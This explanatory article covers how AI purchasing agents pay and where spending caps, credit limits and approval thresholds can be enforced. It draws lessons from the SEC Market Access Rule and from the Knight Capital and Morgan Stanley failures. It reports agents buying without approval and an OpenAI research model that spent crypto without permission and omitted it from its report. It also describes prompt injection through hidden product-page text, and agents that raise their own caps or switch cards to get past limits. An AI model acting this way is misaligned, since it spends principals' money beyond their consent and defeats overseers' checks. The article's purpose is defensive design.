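# Spending caps, credit limits and human approval thresholds for AI purchasing agents

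## How an AI agent pays, and the kinds of limit on its spending

A purchasing agent is an AI system that can choose goods or services and start a payment for them. The person or firm whose money it spends is its principal. A principal might ask for a pair of headphones, a hotel room or a month of cloud computing, and the agent then searches, compares the options and pays. Because the agent can pick the wrong item, pay twice or follow instructions that a stranger planted on a web page, principals and payment firms limit what it may spend. A payment above a certain sum either fails or waits for a person to approve it. Finance has long used similar limits. Since 2011, for instance, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Market Access Rule has required US securities brokers to check every order against preset credit or capital limits.

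### The agents that buy today

Forter, a firm that screens online merchants' orders for fraud, recorded 197 times as many agent orders on its network in the days around Black Friday 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. Meta's Muse accounted for 53% of agent orders in the week to November 29, xAI's Grok for 19% and OpenAI's ChatGPT for 18%, according to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026). Meta had introduced Muse on September 8 of that year (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). The average agent order that season was $218, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly.

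These are one company's figures, and the multiple of 197 is so large mostly because agents placed few orders a year earlier. Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that Target's chief executive still attributed only a small amount of sales to agents. About 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

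Other agents buy things that no shopper would, such as a single query to a data feed. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the payment systems for such purchases. Under x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started, a server answers the agent's request with the web's "payment required" code and machine-readable instructions. The agent then pays and repeats the request, without needing a person's approval. An agent that shops at ordinary stores mostly has to pay as shoppers do, usually by card.

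### One purchase, from request to settlement

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to buy wireless headphones for no more than $120, and the agent finds a pair for $110. The agent may order through the store's web pages, filling in the forms as a shopper would, or through a commerce protocol, a shared format that gives the agent access to the store's checkout. On Forter's network, agents placed 80% of their orders through store pages in the week of November 23, up from 15% in the week of September 7. Muse, an agent that buys through store pages, arrived between those two weeks.

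To pay the store, the agent can supply either a card number that the principal saved or a payment token. A token is a substitute for the card number that a card network can tie to one agent and restrict in use. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI opened to some US subscribers in November 2026, uses tokens. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that once the principal has approved a purchase, the network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, and that neither the agent nor the store sees the real card.

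From here the payment follows the same path as any other online card purchase. Payment Expert's *The four-party card model* (2026) lists the parties as the cardholder, the merchant, the issuer and the acquirer. The issuer is the bank or payment firm that provides the card, and the acquirer is the merchant's bank. Visa and Mastercard run the networks that connect issuers and acquirers. Most stores also use a payment processor, a company that connects them to the acquirer. The store sends a request for $110 to its processor, and the request passes through the acquirer and the card network to the issuer. The issuer approves or declines it, and the answer returns along the same route.

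The issuer decides whether to approve a payment by running a few automated tests. According to *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), a tutorial for Federal Reserve analysts, the card must be valid, the account must be open and in good standing, and it must have enough buying power for the amount. These tests don't check whether the principal wanted the item. Fraud checks also run at several points in the process. Mastercard put its network's average response time at 130 milliseconds.

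If the answer is yes, the issuer has authorized the payment, but no money has moved yet. The issuer holds $110 of the principal's funds or credit, and the merchant collects it later in a separate step called capture. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* gives the example of a hotel, which often authorizes the full bill before the guest arrives and captures it at checkout. For online purchases, the hold generally lasts seven days, or five for Visa payments that the merchant initiates, and it lapses if the merchant hasn't captured the money by then. The merchant can also capture less than the authorized amount, which frees the rest. For certain online card payments it can capture more, which is a problem for anyone relying on a limit because the issuer may have checked a smaller amount than the principal ends up paying.

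Clearing and settlement follow capture. Merchants send their authorized payments to the acquirer in batches, typically at least once a day. The network sorts the payments by issuer and works out what each bank owes. The banks then settle, and the issuer debits the principal's account.

Many parties can stop a purchase before it is authorized. The agent's operator can decline to submit it, the wallet provider can withhold the token, and the issuer can decline the payment. Stores can also block agents altogether. Constantin reported that United Airlines would block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. Fraud systems sometimes reject agents' legitimate orders too.

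Once a payment is authorized, it soon becomes hard to stop. Under the Mastercard rules that Herbst-Murphy described, an issuer has to honor an authorized payment if the merchant and the acquirer submit it on time. The merchant can still cancel before capture, but may have very little time to do so. According to WooCommerce's *Authorize and Capture Guide*, the store software's Stripe extension captures agents' orders automatically, even if the store's settings call for later capture, unless the merchant has switched on manual capture in Stripe's own dashboard. After capture, the principal can only ask the store for a refund or open a dispute through the issuer. A limit meant to keep money from leaving therefore has to act at authorization or earlier.

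### Caps, credit limits and approval thresholds

Three different controls go by the name of "limit", and a principal who has one of them may wrongly assume the protection of another.

A spending cap limits how much money an agent can spend from an account. It can apply to one payment (a per-purchase cap) or to all the agent's payments over a stated period or task (a total cap). The agent doesn't need to hold any money itself. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that a company can keep its cash in one place and give its agent permission to spend some of it.

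A credit limit is the most that a lender or broker will cover for a customer. A card issuer sets it to protect itself in case the customer cannot pay, and it applies to all spending on the account, no matter who does it. If an agent has the actual number of a card with a $5,000 credit limit and no spending cap, it can in principle spend whatever remains of the $5,000.

An approval threshold is the value above which a person must approve a purchase before it goes ahead. The threshold passes the decision to that person rather than refusing the purchase itself, so its usefulness depends on what they do.

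For example, a principal's card might have a $5,000 credit limit, while the agent has a per-purchase cap of $250, a total cap of $600 a month and an approval threshold of $100.

| The agent tries to spend | Agent's spending so far this month | Credit left on the card | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0 | $4,000 | Goes through |
| $140 | $60 | $3,940 | Waits for the principal |
| $320 | $200 | $3,800 | Fails: over the per-purchase cap |
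| $90 | $540 | $3,460 | Fails: the month's total would reach $630 |
| $60 | $0 | $20 | Issuer declines, though both caps have room |

What happens to the $320 order depends on whether the cap is a hard block or a soft block. A hard block stops the order, and the person at the screen cannot override it; the order can go through only if someone with the authority to do so changes the cap. A soft block is a warning that the person can dismiss. If an agent is operating the screen, it may be able to dismiss the warning itself, so a soft block works only if the warning reaches a person and the agent cannot respond to it.

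### Buying with the person present, and buying while the person is away

Two modes of buying appear in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification of an open standard for payments by agents. In the person-present mode, the principal sees the final basket and approves both it and the payment. In the person-absent mode, the principal approves a set of constraints beforehand, and the agent later puts together a purchase that fits them and approves it on the principal's behalf. (AP2 records either kind of consent in a signed digital document, a mandate.)

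"Present" refers only to the moment of approval. A Muse user can ask for a gift, close the app and leave the agent to compare options, but the agent needs the user's approval at checkout. Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). If the same rule holds in every country where Muse operates, a person approved more than half of the agent orders that Forter counted in Black Friday week. ChatGPT Wallet is just as strict for now. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase, in which the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate whole purchases to the agent, within limits on spending, categories or time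 periods.

Simpler forms of buying without the person present already exist. An Amazon customer can tell the Alexa for Shopping assistant to buy a T-shirt when the price falls to $15 or less, and the assistant watches the price and completes the order with the default payment method. The target price is in effect a per-purchase cap for one item. This is close to Level 1 on the four-level scale of autonomy that Mao and colleagues use, where an agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits and people handle the exceptions. At Level 2, the agent makes a broad range of transactions under a policy, and people periodically review those transactions. At Level 3, people set only high-level goals and constraints.

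A purchase that begins without the person present can also end up needing their approval. Under AP2, the merchant or the firm that supplies the payment credential can return an error that brings the person back to approve the final basket, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*. An approval threshold has much the same effect, since the person has to return only for purchases above it.

### Four ways agent spending goes wrong

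A common failure is buying the wrong thing. For example, an agent asked for printer ink might order cartridges that fit a different printer. Wahba reported that Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 trips each, and that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood the shopper's preferences or did not know what to ask. A per-purchase cap blocks a mistaken purchase only if it costs more than the cap. Human approval can catch cheaper mistakes too, if the threshold is low enough to trigger a review and the person reads the basket. On Forter's network, 72% of agent orders came to $200 or less, so a $200 threshold would leave those orders unreviewed.

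In a runaway loop, an agent that never receives a confirmation page might order the same $40 cable once a minute all night. Eight hours of this would produce 480 orders totaling $19,200, but each order is far below both the $250 cap and the $100 approval threshold in the example above. The $600 total cap stops the purchases after the fifteenth cable. Without a total cap, the next fixed barrier is the card's credit limit, which would stop them at 125 cables if the full $5,000 was available at the start. The store or the issuer's fraud checks might step in sooner.

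A seller, or anyone else who can put text where the agent will read it, can also manipulate the agent. For example, a product page might include white text on a white background that tells agents to add a $90 warranty. Security researchers call the hidden-text version prompt injection. This differs from an honest mistake because the attacker can guess the limits and stay under them, such as by charging $90 when the threshold is $100. Caps still limit the loss. A list of permitted merchants keeps the agent away from a fraudulent store but doesn't stop a dishonest offer from a store on the list. The AP2 specification treats the agent itself as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary deterministic code, never a language model, to check each purchase against the principal's constraints.

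An agent can also go beyond its task, for example by booking a flight when it was told only to find out the price. A dollar cap limits the cost but is unlikely to block the booking, since the price may be fair and the airline honest. Requiring approval works well here, because a principal who expected a price and receives a payment request can immediately see the mistake. When the principal is away, the limit has to restrict the merchant, type of goods or date to fit the task, as well as the amount. Card systems have done this to a small extent for years. Herbst-Murphy noted that when someone pays with a prepaid card that draws on a US health savings account, the authorization also checks whether the purchase qualifies under the tax rules for such accounts.

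## The broker's limits under the SEC Market Access Rule

US stock exchanges admit only registered brokers as members, so everyone else has to trade through one. Orders sent through a broker carry its market participant identifier, a code that identifies the broker to the exchange, and the broker is legally responsible for every trade under that code. The broker is like a principal whose agent shops with the principal's card, because customers choose the orders and the broker may have to pay for them.

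By 2010, many brokers were letting hedge funds, banks and other large customers send orders to exchanges electronically under the broker's code. Some of these orders passed through the broker's own systems first. Others went straight to the exchange, an arrangement the industry called sponsored access, which saved time and money. Some brokers that offered sponsored access ran no checks before the orders arrived, a practice nicknamed "naked" access. These brokers might not know what their customers were trading in their name, and they had no way to stop it.

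When the SEC (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, it calculated how much a malfunctioning trading algorithm could order before anyone noticed. Algorithms could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. At 1,000 orders a second, an algorithm that repeatedly ordered 300 shares at $20 would enter 120,000 orders in two minutes, each worth only $6,000 but totaling $720 million. The agency also cited May 6, 2010, when markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered, as evidence of how fast prices could move.

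Nearly all of the 47 comment letters supported the rule's aim, but commenters disagreed about its scope. Some wanted it to cover only naked access. The SEC applied it to all orders that brokers send to exchanges, including those for a broker's own account, because computer malfunctions and typing errors can happen in any of these arrangements. Other commenters wanted the exchanges to run the checks. The SEC let brokers use tools that exchanges provide but kept the duty with the broker. If a customer trades in several places, each exchange receives only some of the orders and can't add them all up.

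Brokers had to comply from July 14, 2011, although the SEC gave them until November 30 for some requirements. The limits seem likely to remain. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611, which protects investors from trades at worse prices than other exchanges display, but Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) lists only conforming amendments to the Market Access Rule, which refers to Rule 611.

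### The two financial checks

The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker to set an overall credit threshold for each customer and an overall capital threshold for its own trading, and to reject any order that would exceed them. Where appropriate, the broker must also set narrower limits, for example on one industry or one security. Some commenters found "where appropriate" too vague to follow. The SEC kept the phrase and told brokers to judge from their own business and customers whether they needed the narrower limits.

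The other control is meant to catch mistakes. A broker must reject apparent duplicates and orders with an inappropriate price or size, whether judged individually or over a short period. The SEC gave the example of a customer who wants 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders total $4,000, so a limit on total value would treat them the same, but a check against the current market price would reject the mistaken one.

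Duplicates are harder to identify because a customer may want to place the same order twice. One commenter asked the SEC to drop the duplicate-order requirement, and another worried that brokers would reject genuine orders. The SEC kept the requirement but allowed brokers to consider the type of customer, its trading patterns and its past orders. For example, ten identical orders in a second might be normal for one customer but a clear sign of a fault for another.

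The whole rule has this flexibility, because it requires controls to be "reasonably designed" but doesn't prescribe their settings. A broker that serves small investors can use different settings from one that serves high-speed trading firms.

Brokers also need controls for regulatory compliance. They must block orders in securities a customer is not allowed to trade, and they must restrict their trading systems to people and accounts they have authorized. Their surveillance staff must receive an immediate report of each completed trade. Brokers can use these reports to see their actual exposure, but the reports arrive too late to replace a check on the order itself.

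### A $5 million limit, order by order

Suppose a broker gives a customer a credit threshold of $5 million, a figure taken from a question in the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). The answers in that document are the views of SEC staff, not rules. Each time the customer sends an order to an exchange, the broker's system subtracts the order's value from the amount available. The customer sends four orders in a row.

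| Order | Value | Total if accepted | Result | Remaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 40,000 shares at $50 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | Goes to the exchange | $3.0 million |
| Buy 15,000 shares at $100 | $1.5 million | $3.5 million | Goes to the exchange | $1.5 million |
| Buy 30,000 shares at $60 | $1.8 million | $5.3 million | Rejected | $1.5 million |
| Buy 20,000 shares at $70 | $1.4 million | $4.9 million | Goes to the exchange | $0.1 million |

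The system counts orders when they enter the market, before they trade. One commenter asked the SEC to let brokers count only completed trades, then block new orders and cancel open ones once the customer had passed the limit. The SEC refused because exposure can build up too quickly. If none of the orders in the table had traded yet, a system that counted only trades would show the full $5 million available and let all four through. The customer could then end up with $6.7 million of shares.

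Counting every order in full can greatly overstate what the broker stands to lose, because some trading strategies place many orders and expect only a few to trade. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount open orders if a reasonable model supports the discount and the broker keeps checking the model's accuracy. For example, if about 10% of a customer's orders usually trade, a broker might count a $2 million order as $200,000. A $5 million limit would then admit $50 million of orders. If half of them traded on an unusual day, the customer would have $25 million of trades, five times the limit.

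The check must be automatic and happen before the order reaches the exchange. The SEC staff ruled out two shortcuts. One is "chase and cancel", in which the broker's system sends the excessive order and immediately sends a cancellation after it. The order might trade before the cancellation arrives. The other is to scramble the order so that the exchange can't process it, which could cause operational problems for the exchange. The staff allowed manual checks only when people handle the order entirely by hand and no electronic system helps carry out the trade, such as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades in person.

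A broker can also divide the total among exchanges. In the SEC's example, a customer with access to five exchanges has a $1 million limit, which the broker splits into five sub-limits of $200,000. The broker may not use the unused part of one sub-limit to raise another. The total stays within $1 million even if the systems that apply the sub-limits share no information, but the customer loses flexibility. If the broker in the table had split its $5 million limit into five sub-limits of $1 million, it would have had to reject all four orders.

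When setting a customer's threshold, the broker should consider the customer's activity in all markets and products, including futures and swaps. After that, according to the SEC staff, the broker only has to subtract from the threshold securities orders sent to exchanges or to alternative trading systems, which are private venues that match buyers with sellers. A customer could therefore have most of its $5 million available while losing heavily on futures elsewhere.

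### Who sets the limit, and who may change it

The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control". The SEC reasoned that customers who could adjust their own limits would in effect be policing themselves. Only the broker's own staff may change a customer's limit during the day, and the broker can't hand this power to an affiliated company, even one that is also a broker. The broker may delegate some of the regulatory checks, but not the financial ones, by written contract to a customer that is a registered broker and knows the final investor better than it does.

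Brokers can still buy the software from someone else, but the supplier must be independent of the customer. Common ownership would disqualify a supplier, and so could depending on the customer for a large part of its business, which might give it a reason to make the checks weak. The SEC staff expected brokers to investigate this themselves and not rely solely on assurances from the supplier or customer. Brokers may install the controls on a customer's premises if they keep verifying that the customer can't tamper with them.

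The staff described the size of the limit as a matter of reasonable business judgment, based on the customer's business, finances and trading patterns. There is no set formula. The broker should be able to show why it chose the figure, how the figure meaningfully limits its exposure and how it checks that the figure remains suitable. A very high limit could fail this test even if the broker's system rejected every order above it. If the customer is another broker, the limit applies to that firm as a whole, and the broker providing access doesn't have to set one for each of the firm's own customers.

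A broker may raise a limit after it has blocked an order. It must first consider whether the increase is appropriate in the circumstances, then follow its supervisory procedures and record its reasons. It must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

A year after the rule took effect, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed stocks, bought and sold billions of dollars of shares by mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) begins its account with preparations for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1, 2012.

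Knight had to update SMARS, its automated order router. SMARS took a customer's order, the "parent", and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. The router still contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

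The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight meant to delete at the same time. On July 27, staff began installing the update in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

Starting at about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were a warning, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and its staff didn't generally read them as they came in.

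Seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer counted the shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes.

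The average trade was therefore about 100 shares, probably small enough to pass a limit on order size. Most of Knight's controls against mistaken orders applied before orders reached its router, SMARS. Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving the router, such as comparing them with those entering it. One control limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders, which Knight had received before the market opened.

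The unwanted shares accumulated in Knight's 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that the firm's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on this account, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. By the end of the 45 minutes, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which together was more than 3,000 times the limit. At that average pace, Knight took on $2 million of unwanted positions in about a second.

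Knight had no automatic block, so it depended on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. Their monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after trades were made. It sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them from memory. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. Because the 33 Account collected positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly work out where these were coming from.

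Knight's technicians made the problem worse while trying to fix it. The firm had no written procedures for such an incident, and the technicians searched for the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and new orders then activated Power Peg there too. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

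Knight lost more than $460 million, and its trades also moved prices for other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the trading volume.

According to the SEC, a simple second check of the installation or a procedure for acting on the emails could have prevented the event. An effective capital threshold would have stopped the orders while the loss was smaller, though it would not have corrected the software. Knight already had this kind of protection in one part of the firm, where certain strategies stopped trading automatically after losses reached a limit.

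Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find the gap. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate real price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Its review under the new rule had a similar weakness. Compliance staff listed Knight's controls and confirmed that they functioned, but didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned or whether PMON could stop an order.

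Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### Morgan Stanley raises a customer's limit twice in a day

Morgan Stanley had a limit that blocked orders, but it failed because staff kept raising it. The customer was Rochdale Securities, a small broker that used Morgan Stanley's electronic trading desk to reach the market. On October 25, 2012, Rochdale trader David Miller received an order for 1,625 shares of Apple. He bought 1,625,000 shares for almost $1 billion. The SEC (2014) said in a press release that he planned to profit if Apple's price rose and to call the order a mistake if it fell.

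About $525 million of the shares went through Morgan Stanley. When Rochdale became a customer in 2009, the desk had placed it in a standard "starter bucket" with a daily limit of $200 million. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2014), the desk raised that limit during the day to $500 million at about 12:39 p.m. and to $750 million at about 3:23 p.m.

Miller hadn't asked for either increase, and he didn't know that he was near the limit. The Morgan Stanley representative who handled his account saw that his orders would exceed it and asked him whether they were mistakes. When he said they weren't, she asked a supervisor sitting nearby to raise the limit. Her question could have caught a typing error, but it didn't protect against fraud because she was asking the person committing it.

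Morgan Stanley required one supervisor to enter an increase with a reason and another to confirm it, but its written procedures didn't tell them what to consider. Supervisors chose the reason from a drop-down menu, and both times they chose "trading style", which was also the desk's most common reason for raising a customer's total limit. They didn't take the first increase into account when deciding on the second. One of the supervisors who confirmed the increases wrongly believed that the limits were mainly meant to catch typing errors.

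The desk had also raised Rochdale's limit from $200 million to $500 million for one day in April 2012, and Morgan Stanley produced no record of the desk ever refusing to raise a total limit when an order would exceed it.

Soft blocks, which staff can override, were no more effective. Miller's orders set off 20 warnings that day, 19 for individual orders above $10 million and one for a wrong price. Staff released all 20 orders within seconds. One triggered a warning at 11:22:53 and was on its way to the market at 11:23:02. A Citigroup trader similarly overrode warnings before a costly error in 2022.

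Apple's price fell, and Rochdale lost about $5.3 million selling the shares. That was only about half a percent of what Miller had spent, but it left the firm with too little capital to keep trading, and it closed in early 2013. A customer's limit should therefore depend partly on how large a loss the customer could survive. Morgan Stanley had no written criteria for setting or raising the limit.

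A court sentenced Miller to 30 months in prison. Morgan Stanley paid a $4 million penalty, also without admitting or denying the findings. A spokesman said the bank had updated its written rules to address the problem, according to Fox Business' *Morgan Stanley Fined $4M Over Rule Lapse*.

### The faults that regulators still find

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, still finds versions of both failures. The *Market Access Rule* chapter of its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists common faults but not how many firms had each one.

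Some firms raise a customer's limit during the day without requiring approval or recording a reason. Others approve a temporary increase but don't make sure the limit returns to its earlier value. If a broker raises a customer's limit from $5 million to $8 million for one large trade and nobody reverses the change, the customer still has an $8 million limit the next morning, although no one decided to make the increase permanent. After several such increases, the limit may have little to do with the broker's original assessment of the customer.

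Another fault is relying on several control systems without considering the customer's total activity. If a broker connected a customer to the market through two systems and gave each a $5 million limit, the customer could place $10 million of orders even with both systems working correctly. The SEC's sub-limits avoid this because they have to add up to the customer's total limit. FINRA gives the related example of firms that don't assess whether a customer is sending excessive messages across different connections and trading venues.

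Some firms set limits that are unreasonable for their business, or can't produce documents to justify them. Some exclude certain types of order from their price checks, so mistaken orders of those types can pass. Others use an exchange's or supplier's controls without understanding how they work, or let the exchange set the limits by itself. A broker that lets the exchange set the limits no longer has exclusive control, even if those limits are sensible.

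The same chapter describes practices that FINRA considers effective. Some firms have an automated control that returns a temporary limit to its original value, and they test whether it does so on time. They also test whether hard blocks stop orders, a test that the $2 million limit on Knight's 33 Account would have failed. When a router splits a large order into pieces, some firms compare the price of each piece with the market price when the first piece went out. This lets them measure the combined effect of many small orders that might each look harmless.

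For soft blocks, FINRA recommends written steps for deciding whether to release an order. The person who releases it should record what they found and why they released it. A supervisor should then review those reasons separately, and the firm should use the results when it assesses whether its controls work.

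## Where an AI agent's spending limit is enforced

A broker can enforce a customer's limit because every order the customer sends through it passes a single checkpoint before reaching the exchange. An AI agent may be able to pay by several routes, and a limit on one does not affect the others. How well an agent's limit can match the broker's protection therefore depends largely on where the limit is enforced and who can change it.

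### The broker's controls and their nearest counterparts

| Securities trading | Agent purchasing | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Issuer or wallet provider | A broker may have to pay for its customer's trades; an issuer normally collects from the principal |
| Customer | Agent | A customer has money of its own to lose; an agent spends the principal's |
| Order | Payment request | An order includes the security and the quantity; a card payment request may include only the merchant and the amount |
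| Credit threshold | Total cap | The threshold depends on what the customer can afford; the cap depends on what the principal wants to spend |
| Erroneous-order check | Per-purchase cap | The check can compare an order with the market price; the cap is one fixed amount |

A broker runs the spending-limit check, as an issuer does, and may have to pay if the check fails, as a principal may. Agent payments usually split these two roles. Because the broker's own money is at risk, it has more reason to keep the check strict than a wallet provider that would lose nothing from a bad purchase.

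The rule's ban on customers controlling their own limits carries over best to purchasing agents. It means that an agent must not be able to change its limit, avoid the check or supply the figures the check relies on.

### From the agent's instructions to the card network

| Place of the limit | Information available there | Can the agent change the limit? | Payments that bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
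| Agent's instructions | The whole task, including what the principal asked for | It can ignore or misread the limit | Any payment the agent decides to make |
| Software that runs the agent | Each action the agent takes through that software | Yes, if it can edit the settings | Payments through a browser or account that the software doesn't check |
| Wallet or smart contract | Amount, currency and recipient | Yes, if it can reach the signing key or the settings | Payments from cards and other wallets |
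| Store | The basket, the price and the customer's account | Yes, if it can open the account settings | Purchases at other stores |
| Issuer | Amount, merchant and time of each payment on the card | Yes, if it can log in as the principal | Store credit, other issuers' cards and cryptocurrency |
| Card network | Card payments on that network, from many issuers | Yes, if it can log in where the principal set the limit | Store credit, other networks and cryptocurrency |

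A limit in the agent's instructions, such as "spend no more than $100", is the easiest to write, but it fails the broker's test because the agent applies the limit to itself. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the writer asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs nearby. Operator bought a dozen and had them delivered, charging $31.43 to the writer's credit card without approval. An ordinary dollar limit would have allowed this, since the mistake was to buy at all. Instructions are still worth writing carefully, because they are often the only place where the principal can explain details such as which ink cartridge fits the printer, but they can't be relied on to stop a purchase when the agent makes a mistake.

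The software that runs the agent can enforce a firmer limit. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) describes companies that give each agent its own identity and permissions instead of an employee's full access. When the agent tries to pay, ordinary code checks the amount, the recipient and the number of recent requests before the payment tool runs. If the cap is $250 and the order comes to $320, the tool never submits it. But many agents can also run programs or use a browser on the same machine. An agent that can edit the file containing the cap can raise its own limit, and one that can open a store's website may be able to pay without the payment tool.

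A spending limit can also be enforced in a cryptocurrency wallet, which holds the secret key that signs payments. The blockchain rejects any payment without a valid signature, so whoever controls the key can refuse to pay. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol, with open-source software, in which the agent sends each request to a separate program that runs eight fixed checks before it signs. The program checks the amount, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the payment method, whether this is the agent's first payment, the balance that would remain, and the agent's daily, weekly and monthly budgets. A request that fails any check goes to the principal's own device for review. The principal can still approve the payment, so an AESP limit is closer to an approval threshold than to a hard block.

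The signing program reads the amount and recipient from the data it is asked to sign, not from the agent's description of the payment. If a manipulated agent requests a signature for a $20 purchase but the data would transfer $2,000, the program checks $2,000 against the limits. If it can't interpret the data, it sends the request to the principal. It also keeps the limits and running totals where the agent can't change them, such as in a file owned by a separate account on the server.

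Wang explicitly assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the signing functions, and accepts that the guarantee is void if it does. It is also still a hypothesis that the protocol's checks will automatically block at least 90% of unauthorized transactions while blocking or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones.

A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold funds, can enforce a spending limit even if the agent has a signing key, as long as the key doesn't also let the agent change the contract. How the agent pays determines which purchases the contract can count. Mao and colleagues describe the Machine Payments Protocol, which lets an agent lock up a deposit at the start of a session and then pay for each use of a service with signed vouchers that stay off the blockchain. The deposit caps spending for the session, as long as the agent can't add to it. A limit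 that counts only blockchain payments would include the deposit but not the individual purchases.

Stores can enforce limits too. According to Cross, Walmart announced in October 2026 that its Agent Profiles feature, due the following month, would let customers cap an agent's spending or require approval for its purchases. A store has the full list of items in the basket, so it could in principle apply a limit to groceries but not to electronics. However, it earns money from each sale and has no information about what the agent buys elsewhere.

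Issuers come closest to the broker's position. An issuer checks the limit on its own systems before any money leaves, and the check works the same way whether the agent is accurate, confused or under someone else's influence. But the issuer usually can't tell whether the $60 spent at an office supply store paid for the right cartridge. A card network has records of payments on cards from many issuers, and a token tied to one agent can separate that agent's payments from the principal's own. The network still has no record of a purchase that doesn't use one of its cards.

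The broker's rule also requires the supplier of the controls to be independent of the customer. ChatGPT Wallet fits that standard awkwardly because OpenAI supplies both the agent and the wallet. The parallel is imperfect because the agent isn't a customer with its own financial interest. The issuer also still has to authorize each payment. A principal who wants a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's developer can set it with the issuer.

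### Money outside the limit

A limit on a card applies only to purchases made with that card. According to InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a shopper wanted an agent's help choosing a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent placed an order without the usual confirmation step and paid for it from the refund. If the refund was a balance at the store, the purchase involved no card authorization, so no cap enforced by the card issuer would have stopped it. The Ukrainian site credits the story to another outlet and names neither the agent nor the store, so the story is weak evidence of how often this happens.

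Saved cards create a larger gap. Suppose a principal gives an agent a virtual card capped at $600 a month, then lets it shop through a store account where the principal's usual card is also saved. If the store selects the saved card by default, the agent can spend up to that card's $5,000 credit limit without using any of the $600. The agent might also switch cards after a decline, as many shoppers would. To the store, this looks like an ordinary second attempt, and the second card's issuer may have no information about the first card.

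A second wallet has the same effect. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI research model spent test cryptocurrency without permission in June 2026 and left this out of its final report, and that OpenAI discovered it only in an audit three months later. The tokens had little real value, but because an agent can omit spending from its reports, anyone enforcing a budget has to take the total from the payment records.

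An agent can spend more than intended even from a single wallet if the wallet holds several currencies. AESP keeps a separate limit for each currency and doesn't convert between them, so an agent with a $600 limit in each of two dollar-backed tokens can spend $1,200. If the principal hasn't set a limit for a currency, a request to spend it fails the checks and goes to the principal for review. This is safer than the usual arrangement with cards, where an agent can freely use any payment source that has no limit set.

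An agent could also multiply its budget by creating other agents, each with its own cap. AESP prevents this by deducting a sub-agent's limit from its parent's remaining budget and counting everything the sub-agent spends against the parent as well. If the parent has $600 left and a sub-agent spends $200, the parent has $400 left. Only the principal can authorize a new sub-agent, and the parent can't approve the sub-agent's requests.

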